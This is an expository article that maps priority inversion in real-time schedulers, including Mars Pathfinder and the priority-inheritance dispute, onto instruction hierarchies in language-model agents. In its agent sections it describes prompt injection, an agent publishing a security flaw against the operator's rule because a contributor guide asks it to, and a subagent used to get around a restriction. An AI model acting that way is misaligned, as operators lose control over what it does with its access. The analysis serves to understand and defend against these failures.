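# Priority inversion in instruction hierarchies for language model agents

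## Instruction hierarchies, agents and schedulers

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out work over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, and sends messages, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Its instructions come from several parties and can conflict. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of instructions, which determines which instruction the agent obeys when two conflict. An instruction's rank is its authority.

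Suppose a company runs a coding agent on one of its software projects. The company is the agent's operator, meaning that it set up the agent and wrote its standing instructions. One of those instructions is to report security flaws only to an internal address. An engineer asks the agent to tidy the login code. While doing this, the agent finds a security flaw. It also opens the project's contributor guide, where the maintainers ask anyone who finds a flaw to post it on the public issue tracker.

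The agent should follow the operator's instruction over the maintainers' guide, because the operator gave the agent its access and is responsible for how the agent uses it. The maintainers wrote their guide for contributors in general, perhaps years before the company had an agent, and anyone who can get a change into the repository can rewrite it. Reporting the flaw internally is also safer, because the company can still publish the report later, whereas nobody can take back a public description of an unpatched flaw.

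An engineer who asks for a change to a project usually wants the agent to keep to the project's conventions, so the agent should still follow the project's guide on how to name a test or format a commit. But the guide's authority comes from the engineer's request, and the engineer ranks below the operator.

### How an agent works

The core of an agent is the model, a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces further tokens, one after another. An ordinary model keeps no memory of the job between one call and the next, so whatever it needs to know has to be in the sequence each time. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can handle at once. Standing instructions use up that room along with everything else, and OpenAI, in *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, advises developers to revisit their task prompts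 and AGENTS.md files to avoid bloated context. (An AGENTS.md file holds a project's instructions for coding agents.)

The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the model's tool calls, starts subagents and assembles the model's input from messages, labeling each with a role that marks its source. The system prompt comes first and holds the standing instructions, usually the operator's. AI companies also write system prompts for their own chat products, which Lawfare describes as generally setting out the model's tone and intended purposes. A user message holds the user's request. In the example, the rule about internal reporting is in the system prompt and the request to tidy the login code is in a user message.

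The contributor guide enters the conversation differently, through a tool, which is a program that the model can call, for instance to read a file or fetch a web page. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes how tool calls work. A system or developer message lists the available tools. The model generates a message addressed to one of them, the tool runs, and its response joins the conversation as a new message with the tool role. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and this repeats until the model ends its turn. So when the agent asks to read the guide, the maintainers' request to publish arrives as tool output.

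An agent can also start a subagent, a separate model session for part of the task. The subagent works from its own context, so it has the operator's rule only if the scaffold or the parent agent passed the rule on. It returns text when it finishes.

When a long job fills the context window, many scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter summary. Truncation is a cruder method. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT truncates conversations that grow too long under a scheme that favours the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An operator's rule is often one line near the beginning, so whether it stays in context depends largely on what the scheme counts as relevant.

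All of this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, including the role labels that separate the messages. A processor with memory protection can stop one program from writing into another's memory, whatever the program contains. An ordinary language model has no equivalent protection for instructions. The operator's rule and the maintainers' request pass through the same computation, and the model gives more weight to the operator's rule only to the extent that its training makes it do so.

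The scaffold also has to assign the labels correctly. In OpenAI's format, the application always sets a message's role, not the model, so a scaffold that pastes an unquoted web page into a user message nominally gives the page the user's rank. OpenAI wants the model to guess where such text begins and ends and to treat it as a quotation, but advises developers not to rely on the guess and to put untrusted material in a marked block or a structured format such as JSON.

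### The orderings that OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI calls its hierarchy the chain of command. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec has six levels, listed here from highest to lowest. OpenAI uses "developer" for the party that the coding example calls the operator.

| Level | Source of the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Model Spec alone | No help with building weapons of mass destruction |
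| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message | Extra rules for younger users |
| Developer | The operator (plus some defaults in the Spec) | Report flaws only internally |
| User | The person who sets the task (plus some defaults in the Spec) | Tidy the login code |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults that context alone can set aside | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Tool outputs, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, images | Post flaws on the public tracker |

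OpenAI has since replaced that version with the one introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated 29 October 2026. The current version groups the guidance under five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent, but keeps the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the ranking as OpenAI setting the boundaries, developers directing their applications within them, and users directing the work subject to both.

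Two additions matter for agents. The first covers what a model infers from earlier conversations, a good deal of which it may now carry over. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that these inferred preferences must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The second, which Mowshowitz points out, is that the model should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action, so the coding agent may not have a subagent post the flaw.

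Under the October 2025 text of OpenAI's Spec, the model applies the ranking roughly as follows. It collects every candidate instruction from the Spec and from the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages, and gives each the level of its source. It then removes any candidate that conflicts with the letter or implied intent of a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. The remaining instructions apply. Recency therefore counts only within a level, so a user's newer request can replace their earlier one but doesn't override an operator's instruction just because it came later.

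The Model Spec's provisions have different levels of authority, so a model that follows a user's request over one of them has not necessarily violated the hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to insult them for fun. The model should generally comply, because the policy against abuse has lower authority than the request. An override is a failure in which the agent follows a lower-authority instruction instead of a conflicting higher-authority one, so counting overrides requires knowing the level of both instructions.

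Tool output, in the bottom row of the table, has no authority by default, but an instruction that has authority can give it some. In OpenAI's example, a coding assistant asked to implement a feature should act in line with AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, even if the user never mentions them. OpenAI tells the model to use judgment, ignoring instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, following those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and asking when an instruction may be intended but could do serious harm. An AGENTS.md file in the working directory deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page deserves none. Under these rules, the agent in the opening example can follow the contributor guide when formatting a commit, but not when deciding whether to publish a flaw, because there the guide conflicts with a developer-level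 instruction.

OpenAI's list of roles doesn't include one for other agents. In many scaffolds, a subagent's report comes back as tool output, so it has no authority of its own. OpenAI requires an agent that delegates to make sure that its subagents, and any subagents they create, work under the same agreed scope and respect later changes to it, including requests to stop.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ranks sources of instructions in a document called Claude's constitution. When Anthropic announced the current constitution in January 2026, it named three "principals", the parties on whose behalf Claude acts: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. In *Understanding Principals*, a chapter of the constitution, Anthropic gives itself the highest authority. Operators come next, trusted much as an employee trusts a manager, and they can extend their own level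 of trust to users.

Anthropic does not count anything else in the conversation as a principal, including tool outputs, documents, search results and other AI agents. An instruction from any of these does not have a principal's authority unless a principal has asked Claude to act on it. The two companies therefore agree about the coding agent, and broadly about the lowest rank, though Anthropic names other agents explicitly and OpenAI relies on the message's role.

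OpenAI's document and the constitution differ more in how mechanically a model is meant to apply the order. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. A Claude model that handles the security flaw well should do so partly because it sees how publication would affect the people who use the software. For most of the conflicts that matter here, the two approaches give the same answer, and a test can score them the same way.

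Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, in part because training cannot cover every situation that arises in use.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read as data, such as a web page, an email or a code comment. The attack succeeds when the agent follows the instructions as if a party with authority had written them.

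The maintainers in the coding example wrote an honest guide for a different reader. An agent that follows the guide and publishes the flaw still violates the instruction hierarchy. A filter that looks only for malicious text would miss this case, because the guide contains none.

### What a scheduler does

Computer engineers encountered conflicts between priority levels long before language models existed. A processor core runs one task at a time, or at most a few, and the operating system's scheduler decides which runs next. In a real-time system, such as the controller of a hospital infusion pump, a correct result that arrives too late can be as bad as a wrong one.

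A task is a piece of work that the scheduler can start, pause and resume. The pump might have one task that checks the drug's flow many times a second, another that redraws the display, and a third that writes a log.

Each task has a priority, usually a number, and the scheduler runs the ready task with the highest priority. Priority here measures how urgently a task needs to run, not its authority over other tasks. The flow check has a higher priority than the log writer, but it does not control what the log writer does.

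The scheduler enforces the ranking through preemption. If the log writer is running when the flow check becomes ready, the scheduler pauses the log writer, runs the flow check, and then resumes the log writer.

Tasks often share data, such as a block of memory holding the latest readings. If one task reads the block while another is halfway through changing it, the reader gets a mix of old and new readings. A lock prevents this. A task takes the lock before it uses the block and releases it when done, and any other task that needs the lock has to wait.

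A critical section is the work a task does while it holds a lock on a shared resource. Preemption does not end a critical section. If the scheduler takes the processor away from the log writer partway through, the log writer keeps the lock because the readings are still half changed.

Priority inversion is a failure in which a high-priority task has to wait for a low-priority one. If a low-priority log writer has locked the readings that a high-priority flow check needs, the flow check has to wait until the lock is released. Designers can keep the wait short, for example with protocols that temporarily raise the priority of the task holding the lock.

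Language model agents can fail in a similar way, in that something of low rank prevails over something of high rank while the ranking itself stays the same. However, priority inversion in a scheduler keeps a high-priority task waiting, and nothing comparable happens in the agent. If the coding agent posts the flaw on the public tracker, it has seen both the operator's rule and the conflicting instruction, and has followed the wrong one.

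But suppose the operator sends an order to stop while a subagent is an hour into rewriting the login code, and the scaffold delivers new messages only when the subagent returns. Then the operator does have to wait for work that ranks far below the order, even though no model has disobeyed anyone. Whether the scheduler's remedies can help an agent depends on which of these is happening.

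## How priority inversion arises and is bounded in real-time schedulers

### The three-task case

Priority inversion can occur with only two tasks and a lock, but the long delays come from a third task. Suppose three tasks, H, M and L, have high, medium and low priority and share one processor. H and L both use a block of data protected by a lock, which M never uses.

At 0 ms, L takes the lock and starts a critical section that needs 4 ms of processor time. H arrives at 1 ms and preempts L, which keeps the lock. At 2 ms, H tries to take the lock and has to wait, so L resumes. M arrives at 3 ms with 20 ms of work. Because M has higher priority than L, the scheduler preempts L again and runs M until 23 ms. L then finishes the last 2 ms of its critical section, and H gets the lock at 25 ms, after waiting 23 ms.

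L's own work accounts for 3 ms of that wait. This is direct blocking, which H cannot safely skip because L has left the data half changed. The other 20 ms comes from M's work, which does nothing to keep the data consistent. This is indirect inversion, because M prolongs the blocking without using the data.

Nothing in the code of H or L limits the indirect part of H's wait. If another medium-priority task arrived at 20 ms with 30 ms of work, H would wait 53 ms, and a steady supply of such tasks could keep H waiting indefinitely. *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) calls this uncontrolled priority inversion. Shortening L's critical section would make M less likely to arrive during it, but if M did arrive then, it would still add its full 20 ms.

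One remedy is to ban preemption during critical sections. L would then run to 4 ms, and M could not interrupt it. But every urgent task that arrived before L finished would have to wait, even if it didn't need the data. Sha and colleagues consider the ban suitable only for very short critical sections.

Butler Lampson and David Redell described priority inversion in 1980, in connection with Mesa, a language for concurrent programming. They suggested running the code that uses shared data at a higher priority than any task that might call it. That works, but someone has to identify those tasks in advance.

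### Priority inheritance

Priority inheritance does not require such a survey. While a task holding a lock blocks higher-priority tasks, it runs at the highest priority among them. In the example, L inherits H's priority at 2 ms, so it outranks M and keeps running when M arrives at 3 ms.

| Time | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 ms | L runs and holds the lock | L runs and holds the lock |
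| 1–2 ms | H runs | H runs |
| 2–3 ms | L runs, H waits | L runs at H's priority, H waits |
| 3–5 ms | M runs, H and L wait | L finishes its critical section, H and M wait |
| 5–23 ms | M runs, H and L wait | H runs with the lock, then M runs |
| 23–25 ms | L finishes its critical section, H waits | M runs, if H has finished |
| H's wait for the lock | 23 ms | 3 ms |

The basic protocol in the 1990 paper has four rules:

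1. Scheduling and locking work as usual. When the holder of a lock releases it, the scheduler wakes the highest-priority task that the holder was blocking.
2. A task runs at its assigned priority unless it is in a critical section and blocks higher-priority tasks. In that case it runs at the highest priority among the tasks it blocks. On leaving a critical section, it returns to the priority it had on entering.
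3. Inheritance is transitive.
4. A task that is not waiting for a lock can preempt the running task if it outranks the priority, assigned or inherited, at which that task is running.

The system must also carry out each change of priority as one indivisible step.

Priority inheritance needs to be transitive when tasks wait in a chain. Suppose H is waiting for a lock that M holds, and M is waiting for a different lock that L holds. L then inherits H's priority through M. If L inherited only M's own priority, a task ranked between M and H could preempt L and delay H indefinitely.

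Inheritance also delays M. In the original example, M waits from 3 to 5 ms while L, which normally ranks below it, finishes with a lock that M never uses. This 2 ms delay, called push-through blocking, prevents a 20 ms delay for H. *The Priority Ceiling Protocol* (Goodenough and Sha, 1988) describes such blocking as the trade-off for sparing high-priority tasks from indefinite blocking.

Sha and colleagues then show that, under inheritance, a task waits for at most min(*n*, *m*) critical sections, where *n* is the number of lower-priority tasks that can block it and *m* is the number of locks through which they can do so. Nested sections count as part of the outermost one.

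A lower-priority task can block H only if it was already inside a critical section when H arrived. Once it leaves that section, H outranks it, so it cannot enter another until H has finished. Each of the *n* lower-priority tasks therefore blocks H at most once. Only one task can hold a lock at a time, so each of the *m* locks also accounts for at most one critical section. With three lower-priority tasks and four locks, H waits for at most three critical sections.

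### Chains, deadlock and the priority ceiling protocol

Waiting for three critical sections may still take too long. Suppose H needs lock A and then lock B. L takes A, M preempts L and takes B, and then H arrives. If L and M each have 3 ms left in their critical sections, H waits 3 ms for A and later another 3 ms for B. This is called chained blocking, and the chain can grow with each additional task and lock.

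Priority inheritance does not prevent deadlock either. Suppose a low-priority task L holds lock B and will need lock A before it can release B. A high-priority task H preempts L, takes A, and requests B, so it must wait for L. L resumes at H's priority and requests A, so it must wait for H. Neither task can continue, and L's higher priority does not help because L is itself waiting. Programmers can avoid this by having every task take locks in one fixed order, and the analysis of the basic protocol assumes that they have prevented deadlock in this or a similar way.

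The priority ceiling protocol removes both problems by making some tasks wait earlier. The designer gives each lock a ceiling equal to the priority of the highest-priority task that may lock it. A task may enter a critical section only if its priority is strictly higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks hold. Otherwise it waits, even if the lock it wants is free, and the task holding the lock with the highest ceiling inherits the waiting task's priority. The other inheritance rules are the same as in the basic protocol.

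In the deadlock case, H and L both use both locks, so each lock's ceiling equals H's priority. L holds B. When H tries to take A, its priority equals B's ceiling but does not exceed it, so H has to wait even though A is free. L inherits H's priority, takes A, finishes, and releases both locks. H then takes them.

Priority ceilings prevent the chain in a similar way. L holds A, whose ceiling is H's priority. M preempts L and requests B, but M's priority is below A's ceiling, so M waits and L resumes. If H then arrives and requests A, it waits only for L. B is still free when L releases A, because M never acquired it.

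Waiting for a free lock in this way is called ceiling blocking. Goodenough and Sha describe it as the tradeoff for avoiding deadlock and chained blocking. A task sometimes waits even when neither would have occurred, and Sha and colleagues accept that their protocol is not optimal. They sketch refinements that avoid some of these unnecessary waits. One of them, the priority limit protocol, does not change the worst case.

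Under the priority ceiling protocol, a task waits for at most one critical section of one lower-priority task, however many tasks and locks there are. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose two lower-priority tasks, X and Y, both block a task H. Both must have been inside critical sections when H arrived. Suppose Y entered first, and X then preempted Y and entered its own. X could enter only because its priority was higher than the ceiling of every lock Y held. But Y can block H only if one of those ceilings is at least as high as H's priority. X's priority must then be higher than H's, which contradicts the assumption that X is a lower-priority task.

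The bound matters because designers of real-time systems have to show in advance that every deadline will hold. Suppose task *i* needs *C*ᵢ units of processor time in every period *T*ᵢ, lower-priority tasks can block it for at most *B*ᵢ, and tasks with shorter periods have higher priority. Sha and colleagues prove that all the tasks meet their deadlines if, for every *i*,

*C*₁/*T*₁ + … + *C*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ + *B*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ ≤ *i*(2^(1/*i*) − 1).

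The first terms count the task's own work and that of higher-priority tasks, and the last counts the time lost to lower-priority tasks. A set of tasks can fail this test and still meet its deadlines, so the paper also gives a more precise test. In its example, the most urgent task needs 40 units of time in every 100, and the middle task needs 40 in every 150 and may be blocked for up to 30. By time 150, the urgent task has run twice, for 80 units. Adding the middle task's 40 units and the 30 of blocking gives exactly 150, so the middle task just meets its deadline. It would fail the test with one more unit of blocking, and it can't pass any test of this kind if blocking has no limit.

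These guarantees require a single processor and tasks with fixed priorities. Each lock must have one holder at a time, critical sections must nest properly, and every task must release its locks by the time it finishes. Tasks also must not suspend themselves, for instance to wait for a disk. Under the ceiling protocol, a task that suspends itself *k* times may wait for up to *k* + 1 critical sections instead of one. The ceiling protocol also requires a complete list of tasks and the locks each may take, which may be hard to draw up for a language model agent that decides on its subtasks as it goes.

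Both bounds count critical sections, not milliseconds. If L never releases its lock, H waits forever under either protocol.

### Mars Pathfinder

The best-known case of priority inversion occurred on NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft, which landed on Mars in July 1997 and whose computer later began to reset itself. Mike Jones of Microsoft recalled that the press reported "software glitches" and a computer "trying to do too many things at once". Jones heard David Wilner explain the cause at a conference and circulated a summary. Wilner worked at Wind River, the company that made Pathfinder's operating system, VxWorks. Glenn Reeves, who had led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, replied with a first-hand account, *What really happened on Mars* (Reeves, 1997), which is the source of the details here.

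One processor ran the whole spacecraft. It reached the instruments through a data bus that worked in fixed cycles of 0.125 seconds and used hardware from the earlier Cassini spacecraft design. At the start of each cycle, the bus carried out the exchanges set up in the previous one. A task called bc_dist then woke and distributed the incoming data. Later in the cycle, another task, bc_sched, set up the next round of exchanges. Each task checked that the other had finished.

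Apart from one operating system task, bc_sched had the highest priority on the spacecraft. The entry and landing task came second and bc_dist third. The other spacecraft functions ranked below these, followed by science tasks such as ASI/MET, which handled the weather instrument.

Most tasks read bus data from a double buffer, a pair of memory areas, one of which can be read while the other is being filled. The exception was ASI/MET, which received its data through a pipe, a message channel supplied by VxWorks, and waited for messages with the standard function select(). Inside select(), a lock hidden from the application programmers protected a list of the channels that tasks were waiting on.

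The failure followed the three-task pattern:

- ASI/MET called select(), took the lock, and was about to release it when medium-priority tasks preempted it.
- bc_dist woke and tried to send ASI/MET the newest weather data. Writing to the pipe required the same lock, so bc_dist had to wait.
- The medium-priority tasks went on running, and ASI/MET could not finish its release.
- bc_sched woke, found that bc_dist had missed its deadline, and declared an error, which reset the computer.

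ASI/MET was already releasing the lock, so direct blocking would have delayed bc_dist very little. Almost all of the delay came from tasks that did not need the lock.

A reset restarted all the hardware and software and ended the activities that controllers had commanded for that day. The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected, but the unfinished activities had to wait until the next day.

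On Earth, the team repeatedly ran the same activities on a laboratory copy. The flight software included a tool that recorded what the tasks and the operating system were doing, and bc_sched's error handler already stopped and saved the recording. The failure recurred in less than 18 hours, and the recording showed a priority inversion.

VxWorks offered priority inheritance as an option for each lock. Wind River had left it off for the lock inside select() to save processing time. Reeves's team used it for locks that protected other critical data, but had not realised that the select() lock needed it too.

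The only practical way to turn the option on was to change a global setting, which affected every lock that select() created from then on. As Reeves explained in *Priority Inversion* (1999), the team did not know how this would affect the rest of the system, whether it would slow the software down, or whether select() would behave differently. Wind River's engineers concluded that the slowdown would be minimal, and that select() would work as before so long as no more than one task waited on any channel, which was true on Pathfinder. After extensive tests, the team sent the spacecraft a patch, and the problem went away.

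The team had seen the failure before landing, but could not reproduce it and set it aside to work on the landing software. It occurred only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were busy. On Mars, data rates and science activity exceeded the best case the team had tested. Reeves defended postponing the problem, arguing that the team had designed the spacecraft to recover from resets, including several in a row during its descent.

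### The dispute over inheritance

Pathfinder became a standard argument for priority inheritance, but some systems programmers rejected the technique. Victor Yodaiken worked at FSMLabs, the company behind RTLinux, a real-time system whose core omitted priority inheritance. In the later edition of *Against priority inheritance*, a paper that first appeared in July 2002, Yodaiken (2004) calls the technique "incompatible with reliable real-time system design".

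Under priority inheritance, when locks nest, the high-priority task H may have to wait for every critical section along a chain, including those of tasks with no apparent connection to it. Adding one task to the system can join two chains and lengthen H's worst-case wait without any change to H. Each time inheritance is triggered, the system also has to stop H, raise the priority of the low-priority task L, restart L, and later wake H. Yodaiken argues that for a critical section of a few instructions, banning preemption is faster and easier to check.

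Yodaiken also points out that inheritance works only if the system can identify which task's priority to raise. Suppose L holds a lock that H needs, and L is waiting for data that a still lower-priority task will eventually write to a pipe. Raising L's priority achieves nothing because L is asleep, and the system usually cannot identify which task will write the data. M can then preempt the writer and delay H indefinitely.

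Locks that admit many readers at once cause similar trouble. Solaris's designers chose to raise only the first reader's priority. If that reader releases the lock before the others, the remaining readers still block the waiting task without inheriting its priority, a problem that tests would seldom reveal.

The most specific criticism concerns rule 2 of the 1990 protocol, which returns a task leaving a critical section to the priority it had on entering. Suppose L takes lock A at 0 ms and lock B, nested inside it, at 1 ms. At 2 ms H arrives and immediately requests A, so L inherits H's priority. L releases B at 3 ms, with 1 ms of work left before it can release A. Because L had its own low priority when it took B, it returns to that priority even though H is still waiting for A. If M arrives at that moment with 20 ms of work, it preempts L, and H waits 22 ms instead of 2 ms. The protocol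 was meant to prevent this delay, and Yodaiken concludes that the published proof of its bounds is flawed.

According to Yodaiken, an early version of VxWorks avoided this error but had a different one. A task kept its highest inherited priority until it had released all its locks, so a low-priority task could keep running at very high priority long after it had stopped blocking any high-priority task.

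Yodaiken advises designing systems so that tasks seldom compete for locks. Programmers can make an operation so short that nothing needs to interrupt it. They can use spare buffers so that a writer never waits for a reader. Or they can give the shared data to one server task, which runs at the priority of its most urgent possible client and handles requests in priority order, breaking long ones into pieces. Pathfinder offers some support for this advice, since most of its tasks read bus data from a double buffer, and the failure came from the one task that used a pipe instead.

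Doug Locke replied a week after the 2002 version came out. Locke was an executive at TimeSys, which sold a real-time Linux with priority inheritance, so Locke and Yodaiken were each defending an employer's design. In *Priority Inheritance*, Locke (2002) accepts most of Yodaiken's technical points but rejects the conclusion, arguing that the possibility of misuse is no reason to do without a tool.

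Locke compares priority inheritance with a simplified protocol that commercial systems commonly use and call priority ceiling. Under this protocol, a task rises to the lock's ceiling priority as soon as it takes the lock, much as Lampson and Redell had proposed. Sha and colleagues thought their full ceiling protocol simple to implement, but Locke calls it expensive and knew of no commercial operating system that had it. The simplified version handles nested locks well and has good worst-case performance. But it changes a task's priority twice for every use of a lock, even when no other task wants the lock, and the developer must know every task that might use it. Inheritance can add almost no overhead until two tasks contend for a lock. Locke recommends inheritance where locks seldom nest and where average speed matters as well as the worst case.

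Locke also reports a test on a heavily loaded computer that measured how far a periodic task strayed from its schedule. With inheritance enabled in the kernel, the largest deviation fell from 76,492 microseconds to 52. This was one test by a vendor on its own product, but a drop of more than a thousandfold is hard to reconcile with Yodaiken's view that inheritance has no place in a reliable system.

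Locke does not discuss the faulty rule. Zhang, Urban and Wu confirm the error and correct it in *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct*. In their version, a task's current priority is always the highest among its own and those of all the tasks waiting for it, directly or through other tasks, so the task does not return to a remembered priority. When L releases B in the example above, H is still waiting for A, so L keeps H's priority.

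Zhang and colleagues proved this version correct in Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They showed that if a task has the highest priority at some moment, and no higher-priority task appears later, then from that moment on it is either running or waiting for a task that already existed at that moment. Medium-priority tasks that arrive later therefore cannot keep it waiting. The proof assumes one processor and no circular waits, and programmers still have to make sure that tasks release their locks in a finite time. The team also found that correctness does not depend on which waiting task gets a lock next.

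Yodaiken was right about the published rule, but the mistake was in one step and can be fixed. The objection about waits without an identifiable owner is harder to answer, and Linux deals with it by restricting what programmers can do. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, still opposed priority inheritance in 2005, writing in the mailing-list thread *priority inheritance* that "Friends don't let friends use priority inheritance" (Torvalds, 2005). Linux supports it anyway. According to *Lightweight PI-futexes* in the Linux kernel documentation, a lock with inheritance involves no kernel work when tasks do not collide, as Locke said was possible. But the lock can have only one owner, only the owner may unlock it, and it cannot admit several readers.

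Brandenburg and Bastoni write in *The Case for Migratory Priority Inheritance in Linux* that, on a single processor, priority inheritance limits inversion to one critical section per lock. On a computer with several processors, this limit can fail if some tasks may run only on certain processors. A lock holder tied to one processor can inherit the priority of a task waiting on another and still have to wait for higher-priority tasks on its own processor.

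### Priority inversion on current phones

Priority inversion still occurs on ordinary phones. In *SuperPass*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured it on a Google Pixel 8 running Android. They studied the thread (the equivalent of a task here) that handles touches and prepares each new frame for the screen. For each of 16 popular apps, they ran ten one-minute sessions of scripted use with 12 other apps in the background. Lower-priority threads blocked the interface thread for up to 210 ms, or about 25 frames at 120 frames a second.

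Most of the delay was indirect, because other threads kept the lock holders from running, as the medium-priority tasks had done to ASI/MET on Pathfinder. At the 99.9th percentile, the holders needed at most 171 microseconds to finish their critical sections, but a single wait for a processor took as long as 183 milliseconds.

Priority inheritance reduced the 99.9th-percentile delay by only 15.6% on average. Android's normal scheduler tries to share processor time fairly, based on how much each thread has already had, rather than always running the thread with the highest priority, so a thread with a raised priority may still have to queue. Many of the locks also admitted several readers at once, up to 24 in one case, but the version of inheritance that Li and colleagues tested raised only a thread that held the lock for writing. Yodaiken had described the same weakness in Solaris. Li and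 colleagues cut the delay by 72% by briefly moving a limited number of lock holders, including readers, to the front of the queue.

How often priority inversion does harm depends on how long tasks hold their locks. In *Unfair by design*, Bilodeau-Savaria and Scherzinger (2026) set up the three-task case in PostgreSQL on Linux. A background task took a lock and did a fixed amount of arithmetic, an urgent task waited for the lock, and a third task kept the processor busy. The urgent task waited 4 seconds when the third task was absent. Adding the third task raised the wait to 71 seconds under one of Linux's real-time schedulers, and under the default scheduler the database aborted and restarted. Under their standard mix of database queries, however, they could not produce a lasting inversion because the background tasks released their locks so quickly.

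## What corresponds to a priority inversion in an agent

To identify a priority inversion in an agent, we need to know what corresponds to the tasks, their priorities, and the lock that one task holds and another needs. Writers on agents use "priority" for two different rankings, so the word alone is not enough to identify the counterpart of task priority.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses "priority" to mean authority. It tests how well models keep an instruction hierarchy when sources of different priority conflict. *AgentRM* (2026), an agent resource manager modeled on operating systems, uses the word to mean urgency. It sorts work into three queues, with user-facing messages first, then subagents' tasks, then maintenance and logging. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a clearer word, "privilege", for the level of authority an instruction gets from the system designer's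 trust in its source.

### Matching the parts

| In a scheduler | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A piece of work, such as a user's request, a tool call or a subagent's assignment | A standing rule, such as "report flaws only internally", never runs and never finishes |
| Priority | No single counterpart. Authority ranks instructions, and some scaffolds rank work by urgency | An instruction can have high authority and low urgency, or the reverse |
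| Processor | The model, which works through one sequence of tokens in each session | The model also chooses what to do next, which a processor does not |
| Lock | Usually none. The nearest thing is whatever one piece of work ties up, such as the agent's turn or a file | The scaffold often has no record of what is waiting for what |
| Scheduler | The scaffold, which decides when each session runs, together with the model, which picks the next action | The model's choice follows no fixed rule |
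| Preemption | Usually none. A user can cancel a run | Cancelling ends the work instead of pausing it |

Standing rules fit the comparison worst. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) divides instructions into directives, which ask for an action, and constraints, which limit what the agent may do. System prompts typically set constraints, and user messages typically carry directives. A directive such as "stop" or "run the password scanner" is much like a task, because the agent can carry it out late or never. A constraint has no start or finish. When the coding agent is about to post a bug report, the rule about internal reporting either governs that action or fails to. Much of the highest-ranking text in an agent therefore has no counterpart in a scheduler, which ranks only tasks.

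The comparison with locks fits agents better than the table may suggest. An agent has resources that only one task can use at a time, even where no programmer has written a lock. When the operator's order to stop has to wait for a subagent, the subagent is holding the parent agent's turn, much as L holds the lock that H needs.

### The active instructions

Kariyappa and Suh give a formula for the instructions that an agent should obey at a given moment. The context *C* is the sequence of messages so far, and each message has a rank *ℓ*. They rank system messages above user messages, user messages above earlier conversation, and earlier conversation above tool output. *I*(*C*) is the set of all instructions in those messages, each with the rank of the message it came from. The active instructions are

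*A*(*C*) = *I*(*C*) ∖ { *i* ∈ *I*(*C*) : some *j* ∈ *I*(*C*) has *ℓ*ⱼ ≻ *ℓ*ᵢ and conflicts with *i* }.

The agent removes each instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Two instructions conflict if following one would violate a constraint that the other imposes. The constraint can be implicit, because an agent has to stay within the scope that higher-ranking parties have authorised. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the inbox, an email that asks the agent to forward a file conflicts with that request, even if nobody has forbidden forwarding.

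In the coding example, the context contains four relevant instructions: the operator's rule on reporting flaws, the user's request to tidy the login code, and the contributor guide's requests to format commits in a certain way and to publish flaws. Only the request to publish flaws conflicts with a higher-priority instruction, so the other three stay active.

Taken literally, the formula sometimes removes too much. Suppose the operator forbids edits to existing test files, the user asks the agent to add new tests to one of them, and the guide's convention is to put each new test in its own file. The formula removes the user's request because it conflicts with the operator's rule. It also removes the guide's convention because it conflicts with the user's request, even though that request no longer counts and the convention breaks no other rule. Under OpenAI's wording of its own rule, only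 a higher-level instruction that itself applies can remove a lower one, so the guide's convention survives, but the model has to work through the ranking from the top down.

### Four ways a higher instruction can fail

| Failure | Definition | In the coding example |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The agent follows a lower-authority instruction against a conflicting higher one | With the operator's rule in its context, the agent posts the flaw publicly because the guide asks it to |
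| Blocking | A higher task or instruction cannot take effect because lower-ranked work holds something it needs | The operator's order to stop waits until a subagent finishes rewriting the login code |
| Indirect inversion | Third-party work that needs nothing the blocked task needs prolongs the blocking | The scaffold keeps pausing the subagent to run unrelated jobs, so the order to stop waits for those jobs too |
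| Displacement | A higher-authority instruction drops out of the text the model reads, or out of effective use, as other text accumulates | Compaction produces a summary without the operator's rule, and the agent later posts the flaw |

Override and displacement can produce the same public post. In an override, the model's input contains both instructions, and the agent acts on one that lies outside *A*(*C*). In a displacement, the operator's rule is missing from *I*(*C*), for instance because compaction deleted it. The request to publish then has no conflicting instruction and becomes active, so even an agent that applies the formula perfectly will publish. An engineer who has kept the exact input to each model call can tell the two apart by checking whether the input contains the rule.

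A rule can also stay in the text but lose its effect because so much other text has accumulated around it. The log looks the same as it would after an override. One way to tell the two apart is to rerun the same conflict without the intervening text. If the agent then obeys the rule, that text caused the failure.

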